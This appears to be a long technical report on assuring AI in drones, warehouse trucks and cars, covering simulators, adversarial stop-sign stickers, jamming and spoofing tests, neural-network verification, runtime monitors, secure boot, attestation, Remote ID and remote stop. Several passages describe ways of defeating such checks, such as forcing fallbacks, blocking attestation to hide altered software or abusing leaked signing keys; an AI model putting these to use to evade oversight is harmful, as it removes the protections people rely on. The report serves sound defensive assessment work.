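Simulation can also test how a system handles events too rare to measure on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The simulated Waymo avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the chain of events, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These figures depend on the accuracy of the simulator, including its assumptions about how the other driver would have reacted.

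The maker should check a simulator by writing down its predictions before testing the real machine. If the simulator predicts that the truck will fail to stop for a dummy in two of 100 test-track runs, and the truck fails in nine, the simulator is too optimistic, since a true failure rate of 2% would hardly ever produce nine failures. The maker should also compare stopping distances, because a simulator can predict the right number of failures when its errors in modeling the brakes and the camera cancel out.

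The track tests should include situations that the maker did not use to adjust the simulator. An assessor can also pick ten simulated failures and ten simulated near misses and stage them with the real truck. To check the simulator's images, the maker can photograph a dummy in a real aisle, recreate the scene in the simulator and see whether the detector makes the same mistakes on both.

If a simulation matches the real device in ordinary situations, that is only weak evidence that it will match in rare ones. Simulations of many machines together are even harder to check. Butler and colleagues warn that programs that coordinate drones well in simulation may leave real drones stuck or swinging back and forth. They recommend test sites that combine physical and simulated drones and deliberately introduce realistic faults.

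### Staged scenarios, attacks and jamming

In a scenario test, the real machine faces a planned event, such as a dummy stepping out from behind a rack. This tests the camera, model, computer and brakes together, so it can find faults that tests of the separate parts miss. But each run takes time, and 30 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about one in ten. A maker that knows the scenarios can also tune its machine to pass them, so the assessor should keep some scenarios secret and vary details such as clothing and lighting.

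In attack tests, testers look for inputs designed to fool the model. In a 2018 experiment, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A model they had trained to read road signs classified it as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames they recorded from a moving car. Studies cited by Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues suggest that quantization can make a model easier to fool, so testers should attack the compressed version.

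The 3/n rule doesn't apply to attacks, because attackers don't pick pictures at random. A detector that passes 30,000 ordinary trials may still fail every time someone wears a particular printed pattern. The best available evidence that a machine resists attack is that skilled testers, given a stated amount of time and a stated level of access to the model, tried to fool it and failed. This evidence goes out of date as attackers learn new methods.

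Drones also need tests with lost and false radio signals. A drone can usually detect that it has lost its position when jamming drowns out a signal. Spoofing sends a false signal, so the drone may fly to the wrong place without detecting an error. Testers measure how soon the drone detects the problem, how far it strays and whether it then lands or returns safely. They should also cut the satellite signal and the operator's link at the same time, since a single jammer can block both. Butler and colleagues point out that robotics software is often built on the assumption of perfect communication, and that losing a link can set off failures elsewhere in the system.

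Most countries forbid people to transmit jamming signals in the open without permission. A civilian maker can instead test the drone in a shielded room, or feed false satellite signals into its antenna socket through a cable. Both methods find software faults well, but neither tests a whole flight. To test a whole flight, the maker needs time on an authorised outdoor range, and many of those belong to armed forces.

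### A minimum test record

An assessor could refuse to consider a safety case that lacks the record below. Several of its entries follow the procedure recommended in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, which includes fixing the questions and scoring before any test and checking agreement answer by answer.

| Entry | What the maker records | Reason to reject it |
|---|---|---|
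| Product tested | Exact model file, conversion software, board, camera and other programs running | Any of these differs from the product on sale |
| Test set | Inputs, correct answers and pass marks, all fixed in advance | The maker changed them after seeing results |
| Original against product | Every changed answer and the largest change in probability | The maker reports only average accuracy |
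| Rare and poor inputs | A separate failure rate for each hazard in the safety case, with the number of examples | Too few examples to support the claimed rate |
| Time and heat | Slowest and typical responses over a full shift at the highest permitted temperature | Any response is slower than the safety case assumes |
| Real trials | Number of independent trials, every failure and the 95% upper bound | The bound is above the target and no other evidence fills the gap |
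| Simulator | Predictions made before the track tests, and the results | The real machine fails clearly more often than predicted |
| Attacks and lost signals | Methods, time spent, and what the machine did | The machine has no safe response to a failure that the testers caused |
| Updates | Changes in each version and the tests repeated for it | The maker did not compare the new version with the old one on the device |

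The assessor should also buy a device from ordinary stock and repeat some of the tests, because a maker could submit an unusually good board or run the tests in a cold room. Comparing the answers and measuring the slowest response would take days, and neither requires access to the maker's training data.

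## Mathematical proof and runtime limits on behaviour

Mathematical verification can cover every input in a defined set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. Engineers can also leave the model unproven and add a simple program that overrides its dangerous commands. Both methods suit small on-device systems better than large hosted models, because a small network has fewer calculations to analyse. Engineers can also describe a machine's behaviour with measurements such as speed and distance, but have no such measurements for a chatbot's answers.

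### Passing bounds through two neurons

To verify a network, an engineer states a property in the form "for every input in this set, the output stays in that set". Software then tries to prove the property or to find a counterexample, an input in the first set whose output falls outside the second.

Suppose a tiny network sets how sharply a warehouse truck steers back to its line. Its only input, x, is the truck's distance from the line, between -1 metre (left) and 1 metre (right). It has two neurons, A and B. Each multiplies x by a parameter and replaces a negative result with zero:

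A = max(0, 0.98x)

B = max(0, -0.98x)

sharpness = A + B

The engineer wants to prove that the sharpness never exceeds 1. The simplest method passes a lower and an upper bound through each step. Since x is between -1 and 1, 0.98x is between -0.98 and 0.98, so A and B are each between 0 and 0.98. Adding their upper bounds gives 1.96, which is over the limit, so this attempt fails.

The property is still true, because A and B are never both above zero. The software can prove this by splitting the input range at zero. When x is between 0 and 1, B is zero and the sharpness is at most 0.98. When x is between -1 and 0, A is zero and the maximum is again 0.98. The two halves cover every input, so the proof is complete. Loose bounds can stop the software from proving a true property, but they cannot make it prove a false one.

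Splitting takes a lot of computation in larger networks. Each neuron that could be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could in theory produce 2^300 cases. Modern tools track how each neuron depends on the input, which gives tighter bounds, and split only where the bounds are still too loose.

### ACAS Xu and larger networks

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small networks that could replace the table and fit in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions. The aircraft follows the instruction with the lowest score. One property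 to prove is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten such properties in 2017 with a program called Reluplex. Some checks took days and some never finished. These checks have since become routine, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu checks within a limit of about two minutes per check. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, which means the network failed those checks.

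The table gives results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on networks of different sizes. A brightness step is 1/255 of the range from black to white.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simplified drone | 275 | Ranges of positions and speeds | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of distances, angles and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
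| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Changes of 1 to 15 brightness steps | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5–7.4 million | Camera moves of about 0.01 mm or turns of about 0.00025° | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network has over 20 times as many parameters as the small YOLOv7 detector, but parameter count is a poor guide to how useful a proof is. The ACAS Xu proofs cover whole ranges of flight conditions, while the VGG16 proofs cover slight changes to 18 pictures.

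The competition also included a simplified YOLO detector. In 66 of 72 cases, α,β-CROWN proved that the detector would still find an object after small changes to the picture. Those pictures were 52 pixels square, whereas the small YOLOv7 detector takes pictures with about 150 times as many pixels. Butler and colleagues estimate that formal methods able to handle models with millions of parameters, the scale drones need, are five to eight years away.

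The set of problems changes each year, so overall scores are a poor measure of progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 groups of problems, compared with 30 in 2026. AI is now helping to build the tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to build the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, against 3,164 for the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

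### What the proofs leave out

A maker of warehouse trucks cannot prove that its detector finds every pedestrian, because the proof would need a formal definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which nobody can write.

Researchers therefore prove the weaker claim that the model's answer stays the same when a given picture changes slightly. A proof might cover a change of one brightness step per pixel, or a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre. A cheap camera in a dim aisle produces more grain than that, and a truck's camera shakes far more. A proof for one picture of a kneeling worker also does not cover the next picture, in which the worker has moved an arm. If the model missed the worker in the original picture, the same kind of proof would show only that it also misses them in slightly changed versions of that picture.

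Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this reduces its accuracy. The competition used several such networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures on which ordinary models score well above 90%. One network classified 83.5% of the test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, the software could also prove that no change of up to two brightness steps would alter the correct answer. For another network, trained to withstand eight steps, these figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A detector with accuracy that low would be a bad choice for a truck, even with strong proofs.

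Compression can also push a network past a limit that the original provably met. Suppose an engineer quantizes the steering network to 4 bits, in a group whose largest parameter is 1.05. The scale is 1.05 ÷ 7, or 0.15, so the parameter 0.98 becomes about 6.5, rounds to 7 and is restored as 1.05. The sharpness at x = 1 is now 1.05, which exceeds the limit. The maker must verify the quantized parameters, since those are the ones the truck will use.

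Even then, the chip's rounding can matter. Most tools' proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real chips round after each step. Ladner and colleagues describe how the competition's organisers had to specify the software version and hardware for checking counterexamples, because a borderline one could pass on one computer and fail on another. A maker can leave a margin for this, for example by proving that the sharpness stays below 0.95 when the limit is 1. PyRAT, which came third, can account for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor, but a drone's graphics chip may round differently.

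Very small number formats don't guarantee stable answers either. The traffic-sign classifiers in the table store most of their parameters as 1 or -1, which suits a cheap chip. α,β-CROWN proved none of the 45 properties it checked for them and found counterexamples to 36.

Verification software can also be wrong. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems on two small image models, but α,β-CROWN proved only 123. Nobody found a counterexample to any of those 200 results, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. An assessor should ask for results from at least two independent tools, or for a proof that a separate program can check. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

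For on-device AI, verification is therefore most useful for small controllers that take a few measurements as input. Even for these controllers, the proof depends on the description of the machine. The drone controller in the table was verified against another small network that approximates how a drone moves in two dimensions, so the proof does not cover gusts of wind or a worn propeller.

### A monitor, a fallback and a rule for switching

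Runtime assurance limits a machine's behaviour while it operates, without any proof about the AI. The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally used it to try out new controllers safely on critical systems. It has these parts:

- an untrusted controller, such as an AI model, which performs well but offers no guarantee
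- a trusted fallback, which is simple enough for engineers to verify
- a runtime monitor, which applies a switching rule to decide which of them controls the machine

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the fallback can be much less capable than the AI. A delivery drone's AI may need to find a garden and lower a parcel between trees, while its fallback only needs to stop and hover. The maker still has to show that the monitor, the fallback and their sensors work, but that is far easier than proving that a detector recognises every tree.

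The standards organisation ASTM has a standard for this design in aircraft, F3269 (2021). Under F3269, the monitor disengages the complex function and starts a recovery function if the complex function is working incorrectly or driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state. ASTM presents this as an alternative to establishing safety at the design stage, or as an addition to it. The standard's worked examples include a system that prevents collisions with the ground and an autopilot based on machine learning. The standard grew out of NASA research on small drones and first appeared in 2017.

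### When a drone must start braking

Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres a second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and takes 0.2 seconds to respond to a braking command. The distance it needs to stop is:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) + speed × delay

This gives 15² ÷ (2 × 5) + 15 × 0.2 = 22.5 + 3 = 25.5 metres. The monitor must take over before the drone gets that close to an obstacle.

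The monitor also needs a safety margin. If it checks the distance 20 times a second, the drone can travel 0.75 metres between checks. If the distance sensor can also be wrong by a metre, the monitor should act at about 27.3 metres. A heavy parcel or a tailwind might reduce the braking rate to 4 metres per second squared. The drone would then need 31.1 metres to stop, even without a margin, so a rule tuned for an empty drone in still air could fail on a delivery.

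The sensor's range limits the drone's safe speed. If the sensor can detect a wall only 20 metres away, the drone can safely fly at no more than about 13 metres a second, however good its AI is. The monitor must enforce that limit all the time, because a drone flying at 15 metres a second could not stop in time after detecting the wall.

These checks need very little computing. The formula takes fewer than ten arithmetic operations, so running it 1,000 times a second takes fewer than 10,000 operations a second, and a microcontroller that costs a few dollars can do millions. The small YOLOv7 detector needs about 40 million times as much calculation as the monitor.

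Running the monitor on a separate chip also makes its timing predictable, unlike the timing of most AI software. The monitor can run on a fixed schedule and apply the brakes even if the AI has frozen.

### Flight tests on a modified F-16

The best recent flight evidence comes from a much larger aircraft, the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 fighter jet that Lockheed Martin modified for autonomy research. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of a runtime limiter on the jet between 9 and 20 September 2024. As the jet approached a limit, the limiter blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller instead of switching abruptly to a fallback. It passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits.

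The tests are good evidence that the method works on a fast aircraft with real delays and disturbances, but weaker evidence that it is reliable, since 14 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%. A human pilot gave the commands, not an AI model, and a fighter jet measures its own speed and position far better than a cheap drone does. The tests also did not depend on a camera recognising anything.

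There are few published results from comparable flights or drives in 2025 and 2026. Most of the new measurements are of monitors for cameras and laser scanners, which researchers have tested on recorded or computer-generated data.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and missed objects

A stopping-distance monitor works if a sensor can measure the distance to the obstacle. It doesn't help when the machine has to know what an object is, for example whether a shape beside the road is a child who may step out. Engineers have therefore built monitors that estimate when a model's answer is unreliable.

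Many runtime monitors use out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data, such as a foggy picture when the training pictures were all clear. It can flag pictures the model would have handled correctly and miss familiar ones the model gets wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls it only one part of monitoring, which should also cover the sensors, the flow of data, the model's response time and its outputs.

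*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combined three monitors for a small YOLOv5 model that finds runways in pictures taken during landing. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the intended range. The second compared simple properties of the picture, such as brightness, with those of the training pictures. The third checked for unusual values inside the model. The model made errors on 20.2% of the 2,212 computer-generated test pictures, under a strict rule for how accurately it had to outline the runway.

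Together the monitors caught 48% of the errors, but they also rejected correctly handled pictures amounting to 31.1% of the whole set. Among the pictures they accepted, the model was wrong 17.7% of the time. Rejecting the same number of pictures at random would have caught 41% of the errors, so the monitors were only slightly better than chance. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many pictures that the model handles correctly to be used in safety-critical systems.

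Heavy blur or noise is easier to detect. The monitor that checked brightness and similar properties caught every error on the most blurred pictures, but only by rejecting all of those pictures. That may be acceptable if heavy blur is rare and the aircraft has another way to land.

Missed objects are especially dangerous because the detector gives no warning. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built a monitor for a detector that finds road users with a laser scanner. The monitor looks for patterns inside the detector over several successive scans. The table shows its false-alarm rate at different sensitivities. The test used 6,019 scans, 918 of which had a missed object in the area ahead.

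| Scans with a missed object that set off an alarm | Other scans that set off a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

At the highest sensitivity in the table, a car with two scans a second would get more than one false alarm per second. If the car braked at every alarm, it would hardly move. The obstacle is accuracy rather than computing power, since the monitor's final step takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an extra signal, not a standalone safety system.

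A monitor that uses a second model can do better on familiar pictures. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compared the internal values of a YOLOv8 detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model. The detector found 64.3% of the people in a standard set of photographs, and 84.5% of the people in the pictures that the monitor accepted when set to a 5% false-alarm rate. The monitor did not improve the detector itself, but discarded pictures in which it was likely to miss someone.

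The figure for accepted pictures was 71.4% on those with rain, snow or fog, but averaged only 34.2% across six unfamiliar types of picture, which also included cartoons and sketches. The low average is a warning that the monitor can fail when the detector does, although a truck will rarely encounter cartoons. The version of DINO used also has about 86 million parameters, more than 14 times as many as the small YOLOv7 detector, so it would add a lot of computation for a cheap chip.

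Waiting for more evidence can reduce false alarms. But *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) explains that a stricter limit on false alarms often delays real alarms. For the drone at 15 metres a second, each second of delay adds 15 metres to the stopping distance.

### Shared sensors, missing fallbacks and removed monitors

A monitor is little use if it relies on the sensor that misled the AI. If the drone estimates distance from its camera and low sun blinds the camera, the AI and the monitor may both miss the wall. A second identical camera would not help much. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that engineers combine different sensors or methods because copies of a system can share the same design faults. A laser rangefinder would work in low sun, but its beam can pass through a clean window that the camera might have recognised.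 The maker has to look for situations in which both sensors fail, as the warehouse truck's assessor did with the worker leaning out of a shelf.

Some machines have no safe fallback. A small drone can hover, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Even hovering can be dangerous. If another drone approaches head-on at 15 metres a second without braking, it covers 48 metres while the first drone stops, and then hits it. The first drone would have to turn or climb instead, so the monitor would need to detect which direction was clear.

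A fallback that prevents one accident can also cause another later. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing filters mostly check for immediate dangers, such as a collision or leaving the road, and not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. A drone that keeps stopping for false alarms may run out of battery before it reaches a landing site. An attacker who learned what triggers the fallback could force these stops on purpose.

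The owner can also remove the monitor. A delivery company has reasons to keep it, since a crash would cost more than the few dollars saved by removing it, though a careless operator might raise the speed limit to finish a route sooner. Someone building an attack drone has no reason to install a monitor that stops it short of obstacles. The engineers who took the modem out of the V2U could also remove a safety chip.

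## Overseeing devices after sale

A maker can build a machine that will not start with altered software, though it cannot stop an owner from unsoldering a safety chip. It can also stay in contact with the machine for years through updates, position broadcasts and logs. The table lists the main tools. Mature-node chips can support nearly all of these tools, so the lack of a connection is usually a bigger obstacle than a cheap chip.

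| Tool | What the hardware needs | Available on mature-node chips | What happens offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Permanent start-up code and one-time fuses | Yes, on many | Works fully |
| Signed models and updates | The same, plus a version counter | Yes, on many | Checks still work, but fixes do not arrive |
| Attestation | A key that ordinary software cannot read | On some | Outsiders learn nothing; the device can still check itself |
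| Broadcast identification | Satellite-navigation receiver, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth radio | Yes | Works, but only nearby receivers pick it up |
| Geographic limits | Satellite-navigation receiver, memory for a map | Yes | Works with the last map installed |
| Remote stop | Radio and a way to verify the sender | Yes | The command does not arrive |
| Event recorder | Storage, a clock and a signing key | Yes | Keeps recording until someone collects the data |

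### Secure boot and signed models

Secure boot checks a machine's software every time the machine starts. The maker creates a secret private key and a matching public key. It uses the private key to add a signature to the software, a short code that anyone can check with the public key but only the maker can produce. The factory burns a fingerprint of the public key into fuses inside the chip, which can be burned only once. At start-up, permanent code in the chip checks the signature on the first program, which then checks the next one.

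Very cheap chips can check software signatures at startup. Espressif's *Secure Boot* covers the ESP32 family, microcontrollers that cost a few dollars at most. On the models Espressif gives times for, checking the first signature takes between 5.6 and 84 milliseconds. *Bootloader Secure Boot*, from the open-source autopilot project PX4, describes a similar check. If the signature is missing or wrong, the flight controller waits for new software and the drone cannot take off.

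Nvidia's Jetson modules have the fuses too, but the buyer has to burn them, according to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*. In *Jetson AGX Orin (R36.3)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a company asked whether a wireless update could turn on this check in devices already in use. It was told no, because someone has to connect a cable to each device. A wireless update can only turn on a later check, which starts after the bootloader.

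Secure boot lets whoever holds the private key decide what software a device runs. A delivery company can use it to keep its runtime monitor in place, but someone building attack drones can buy new modules and either leave the fuses unburned or burn in their own key.

The checks do not automatically cover the AI model. On a Jetson, the fuse-based check ends at the bootloader, and later software has to verify everything else. The model is often an ordinary file, so an attacker could replace it without changing other programs unless the device maker adds a check for that file. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, but quantizing a model changes the file, so the signature no longer matches. The device maker has to sign the quantized version, preferably after testing it. The signature shows only who approved the model, so a detector that misses kneeling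 workers will still pass the check if the device maker signed it.

Updates use the same signatures. The machine stores the new version in spare memory, checks it and restarts. It should also keep a version counter that can only go up, so that an attacker can't install an old version with a valid signature and a known flaw.

Updates then depend on the maker's private key. Espressif warns that attackers can sign malicious software if the key leaks. If the maker loses it, the devices can never receive another update. Many ESP32 chips can hold three public keys, so the maker can cancel one and switch to another, but a machine that never connects will keep accepting software signed with the leaked key. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot project, has its own private key. ArduPilot's *Creating Tamperproof Firmware* describes it as a way for a senior developer to help partners in an emergency.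 This could rescue a small maker that has lost its key, but a thief who stole ArduPilot's key could sign software for every board that accepts it.

### Repeated attestation in flight

Attestation lets an outsider check which software a device is running. The outsider sends the device a random number. A protected part of the chip computes a hash of the software, signs the hash together with the random number and sends back the result. The outsider then compares the hash with that of the approved version. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.

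Ordinary software must not be able to access the signing key. Some microcontrollers, including 40-nanometre ones, can keep the key in a protected area called TrustZone-M, designed by the British company Arm. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes a system that uses TrustZone-M to protect sensitive parts of a model and provide evidence that the chip ran the model correctly. The microcontroller on PX4's example board has an older design without TrustZone-M, so a chip that supports secure boot may still be poorly equipped for attestation.

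A measurement at start-up cannot detect an attack that takes over the software later. A more thorough method records the path a program takes as it runs, but *ENOLA* (Armanuzzaman, 2025) explains that microcontrollers cannot send that much data. *ENOLA*'s method reduced the data by an average factor of 52 on a standard set of test programs.

Butler and colleagues want drones to repeat attestation throughout a flight, without depending on a central authority. Their goal for 2028 is a check every 100 milliseconds that adds less than 5% to the drone's computing load. This is still a research target, so it is too early to write it into a rule.

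The target is much harder to meet for large models. If the check may take 5% of each 100 milliseconds, it has 5 milliseconds. Measuring all 12 MB of the small YOLOv7 detector in that time requires reading 2.4 GB a second, which is within the Orin Nano Super's memory bandwidth. Measuring a 4 GB language model would require 800 GB a second, about eight times what the board can read.

*AttestLLM* (2025) reduces the work by checking only a few of a language model's layers at a time. Suppose an attacker has altered one of 32 layers and each check examines two at random. Each check has a 1 in 16 chance of examining the altered layer, so it takes 47 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it, or about five seconds at one check every 100 milliseconds.

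A timer inside the device triggers AttestLLM's checks, so they do not need a network. If a check fails, the device resets itself. A reset may be fine for a phone, but a drone that restarts its computer while flying over a street could crash. A drone that fails a check should instead switch to a simple fallback and land.

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) warns that intermittent or poor links make attestation, a remote check of a device's software, less reliable. If an operator grounds a drone after one missed check, anyone with a jammer can ground it. But if the operator ignores missed checks, an attacker can hide altered software by blocking them. For a delivery drone, a reasonable compromise is to let it finish the flight but require a successful check before the next one.

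### Remote ID

The FAA generally requires drones to broadcast their identity and position through a system called Remote ID. According to *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), a standard message contains a serial number or temporary session number, the positions and altitudes of the drone and its control station, the drone's speed, the time and any emergency. Owners of older drones can add a broadcast module, or fly without one in approved areas.

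A phone within range can usually pick up a drone's broadcast, but only the FAA and authorised agencies can match the number in it to a registered owner. The FAA had proposed that drones also send the data over the internet, but dropped the idea after public opposition and technical problems.

ASSURE, a university research alliance that works with the FAA, provides the best field evidence in *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025). Its researchers placed receivers near airports and other aviation sites. *Three Take-Aways from the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) reports that they analysed more than 6,000 flights and that the receivers were reliable within a mile but detected almost nothing beyond ten miles. Most flights lasted less than 35 minutes, which gives the police little time to find a pilot, and no national network combined the receivers'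 data. The records are still useful after an accident, and in one case they showed the path of a drone that flew into the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis.

In April 2025, only 50% of commercial drone registrations (207,665 of 415,095) and 31% of recreational ones (139,166 of 456,169) listed Remote ID equipment. These are shares of registrations, although McNabb describes them as the shares of drones "actually broadcasting". The number of drones that broadcast on a given day could be lower, because equipment can be faulty or switched off. The law firm Rupprecht Law found that 62% of registered aircraft from DJI and three other makers appeared not to comply. Its count of 4,612 such aircraft implies a total of only about 7,500, far too few to include all of DJI's registered drones, so the 62% is not a reliable estimate for drones in general.

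Police also need to know how to use the system. *Drones* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that state, local and tribal police forces knew little about Remote ID. By January 2026 the FAA had built a tool for looking up registrations, and in March it demonstrated an app to police at a conference. A separate app from the Department of Homeland Security was due in August 2025, but GAO still listed it as unfinished in 2026. The FAA says its pending rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight will set out how to provide live data over a network.

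Remote ID messages are also easy to fake, because the US rules do not require proof of who sent them. A false broadcast could make another drone swerve to avoid an aircraft that does not exist. *TBRD* (2025) proposes that each drone add a code to its messages, computed with a secret key, and reveal the key a little later. A receiver that has kept the earlier messages can then check them, and an attacker learns the key too late to forge them. This would stop an outsider from impersonating a drone, but a drone's owner could still broadcast a false position.

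### DJI's no-fly zones

In 2013, DJI introduced limits that kept its drones out of restricted areas. Fortune (2015) described how a drone compared its satellite position with a stored map and stopped short of restricted zones. A 2015 update let users with verified accounts unlock some of these zones. The check works offline, but an offline drone will not receive new restrictions, such as one around a wildfire.

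On 13 January 2025, DJI turned its US no-fly zones into warnings that pilots can ignore. It had begun the same change in parts of Europe a year earlier. DJI (2025) argued that operators are responsible for their own flights, that regulators now publish official maps, and that Remote ID makes enforcement easier. According to AOPA's *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, some people suspected DJI of retaliating against American restrictions, which the company denied.

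ASSURE warned that the change could lead more drones to enter protected airspace. Its own flights took place before the change, between November 2023 and November 2024, so they cannot show whether that happened. A DJI drone weighing less than 250 grams hit a firefighting aircraft in Los Angeles and damaged its wing, but this was in the week before the US change, so it is not evidence of the change's effect either. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) notes that pilots can switch off Remote ID on drones this light and that the drone may not have been broadcasting. The FBI had to look for the pilot by other means, and he later pleaded guilty.

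The case shows a gap in DJI's argument. Remote ID can help police find a pilot after a flight that a no-fly zone could have prevented. A determined user could get around either one, but no-fly zones already stopped most careless users. Remote ID was a poor replacement for them, since only half of commercial registrations listed the equipment.

### The dispute over remote stop

Stopping devices remotely can prevent harm after a theft or the discovery of a dangerous fault. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. When the machines reached Chechnya, the thieves found that someone had locked them remotely. A maker that found a dangerous error in its driving model could also halt a whole fleet within minutes, long before it had a corrected model.

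An attacker who stole the maker's credentials could use the same function to halt every connected tractor at harvest time. Butler and colleagues warn that when many operators control many drones, an attacker who intercepts one link could in theory compromise the entire fleet.

The manufacturer may also be a concern. In 2025, Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. It found that Yutong had remote access to the bus's battery and power controls and could in theory stop the bus. Ruter did not find that Yutong had tried to do so, but a government could order a company to use such access. Similar fears partly explain the US import bans on connected cars and drones.

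Tracking also reduces privacy, since Remote ID broadcasts the pilot's position as well as the drone's. A temporary session number hides the drone's serial number but not the pilot's position, which in war can get the pilot killed. In March 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, complained that Russian forces were using DJI's own tracking system.

A designer can reduce these risks by limiting what a remote command can do. A warehouse truck might accept a remote order to slow to walking pace but not one to steer. Each machine can have its own key, so that a stolen key works on only one machine, and the maker can require two people to approve any order that affects the whole fleet. The owner should also be able to see every command the machine has received. None of this stops a government that controls the maker, so for buses or power stations the owner may want to hold the keys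 itself. A slow truck that always works near staff may need only a stop button that they can press.

### Event recorders

After an accident, investigators need to know what the model detected and what the machine did. Suppose a recorder stores 20 objects per picture, at 16 bytes each, for 30 pictures a second. It would record about 35 megabytes an hour, so a 32 GB memory card could hold more than 900 hours. The recorder should also save the last minute or so of video before a crash, because a list of detections does not include objects the model missed.

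The EU has required data recorders in all new cars since July 2024, but they were not designed to monitor AI models and mainly store measurements such as speed and braking. Drones are further behind. Butler and colleagues report that they lack standard logs and tamper-evident recorders, and recommend developing both within two to four years. To make a log tamper-evident, the recorder can add to each entry a short code computed from the previous one, so that deleting an entry leaves a detectable mismatch. It then signs the latest entry with a protected key.

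Espressif recommends encrypting a chip's stored data, which makes it harder for a thief to copy the model but can also keep investigators from reading the data. Investigators could read the code from the Zaporizhzhia drone only because its module was unencrypted. A civilian maker can encrypt its logs and keep a key for accident investigators, provided it protects that key as carefully as the one it uses for updates.

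### A fault too rare to find before sale

Suppose a maker sells 50,000 devices and each runs for 100 hours a year, or 5 million hours in total. A fault that occurs once per million hours will appear about five times a year. If the maker tested the device for 10,000 hours before sale, it had only a 1% chance of seeing the fault. A 95% chance would have required about 3 million hours of testing, which no ordinary maker could afford.

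Under-reporting can hide the fault after sale as well. If there are five failures a year on average and owners report one in five, the maker can expect one report a year and has a 37% chance of receiving none. An update that doubled the failure rate would raise the expected number of reports to two. Chance alone would produce two or more reports in about a quarter of years, so the maker might see nothing unusual. With automatic logs from every device, the maker would see failures rise from five to ten. Chance alone would produce ten or more failures in only about 3% of years.

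Even after the fault is found, it remains in every device that does not receive the corrected model. If the corrected model reaches 80% of the devices, the other 10,000 will still have about one failure a year in total.

### Crash reports and the Tesla recall

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance. Under the June 2025 version of this requirement, companies must report a crash within five days if the system was active in the 30 seconds before it and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies with driverless cars must also report many crashes that are less serious.

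These reports are good for finding patterns but poor for ranking companies, because they omit the miles each company's cars have driven. A maker that collects data automatically will also learn of more crashes than one that depends on owners to report them, so a ranking could penalise the company that monitors its cars most carefully.

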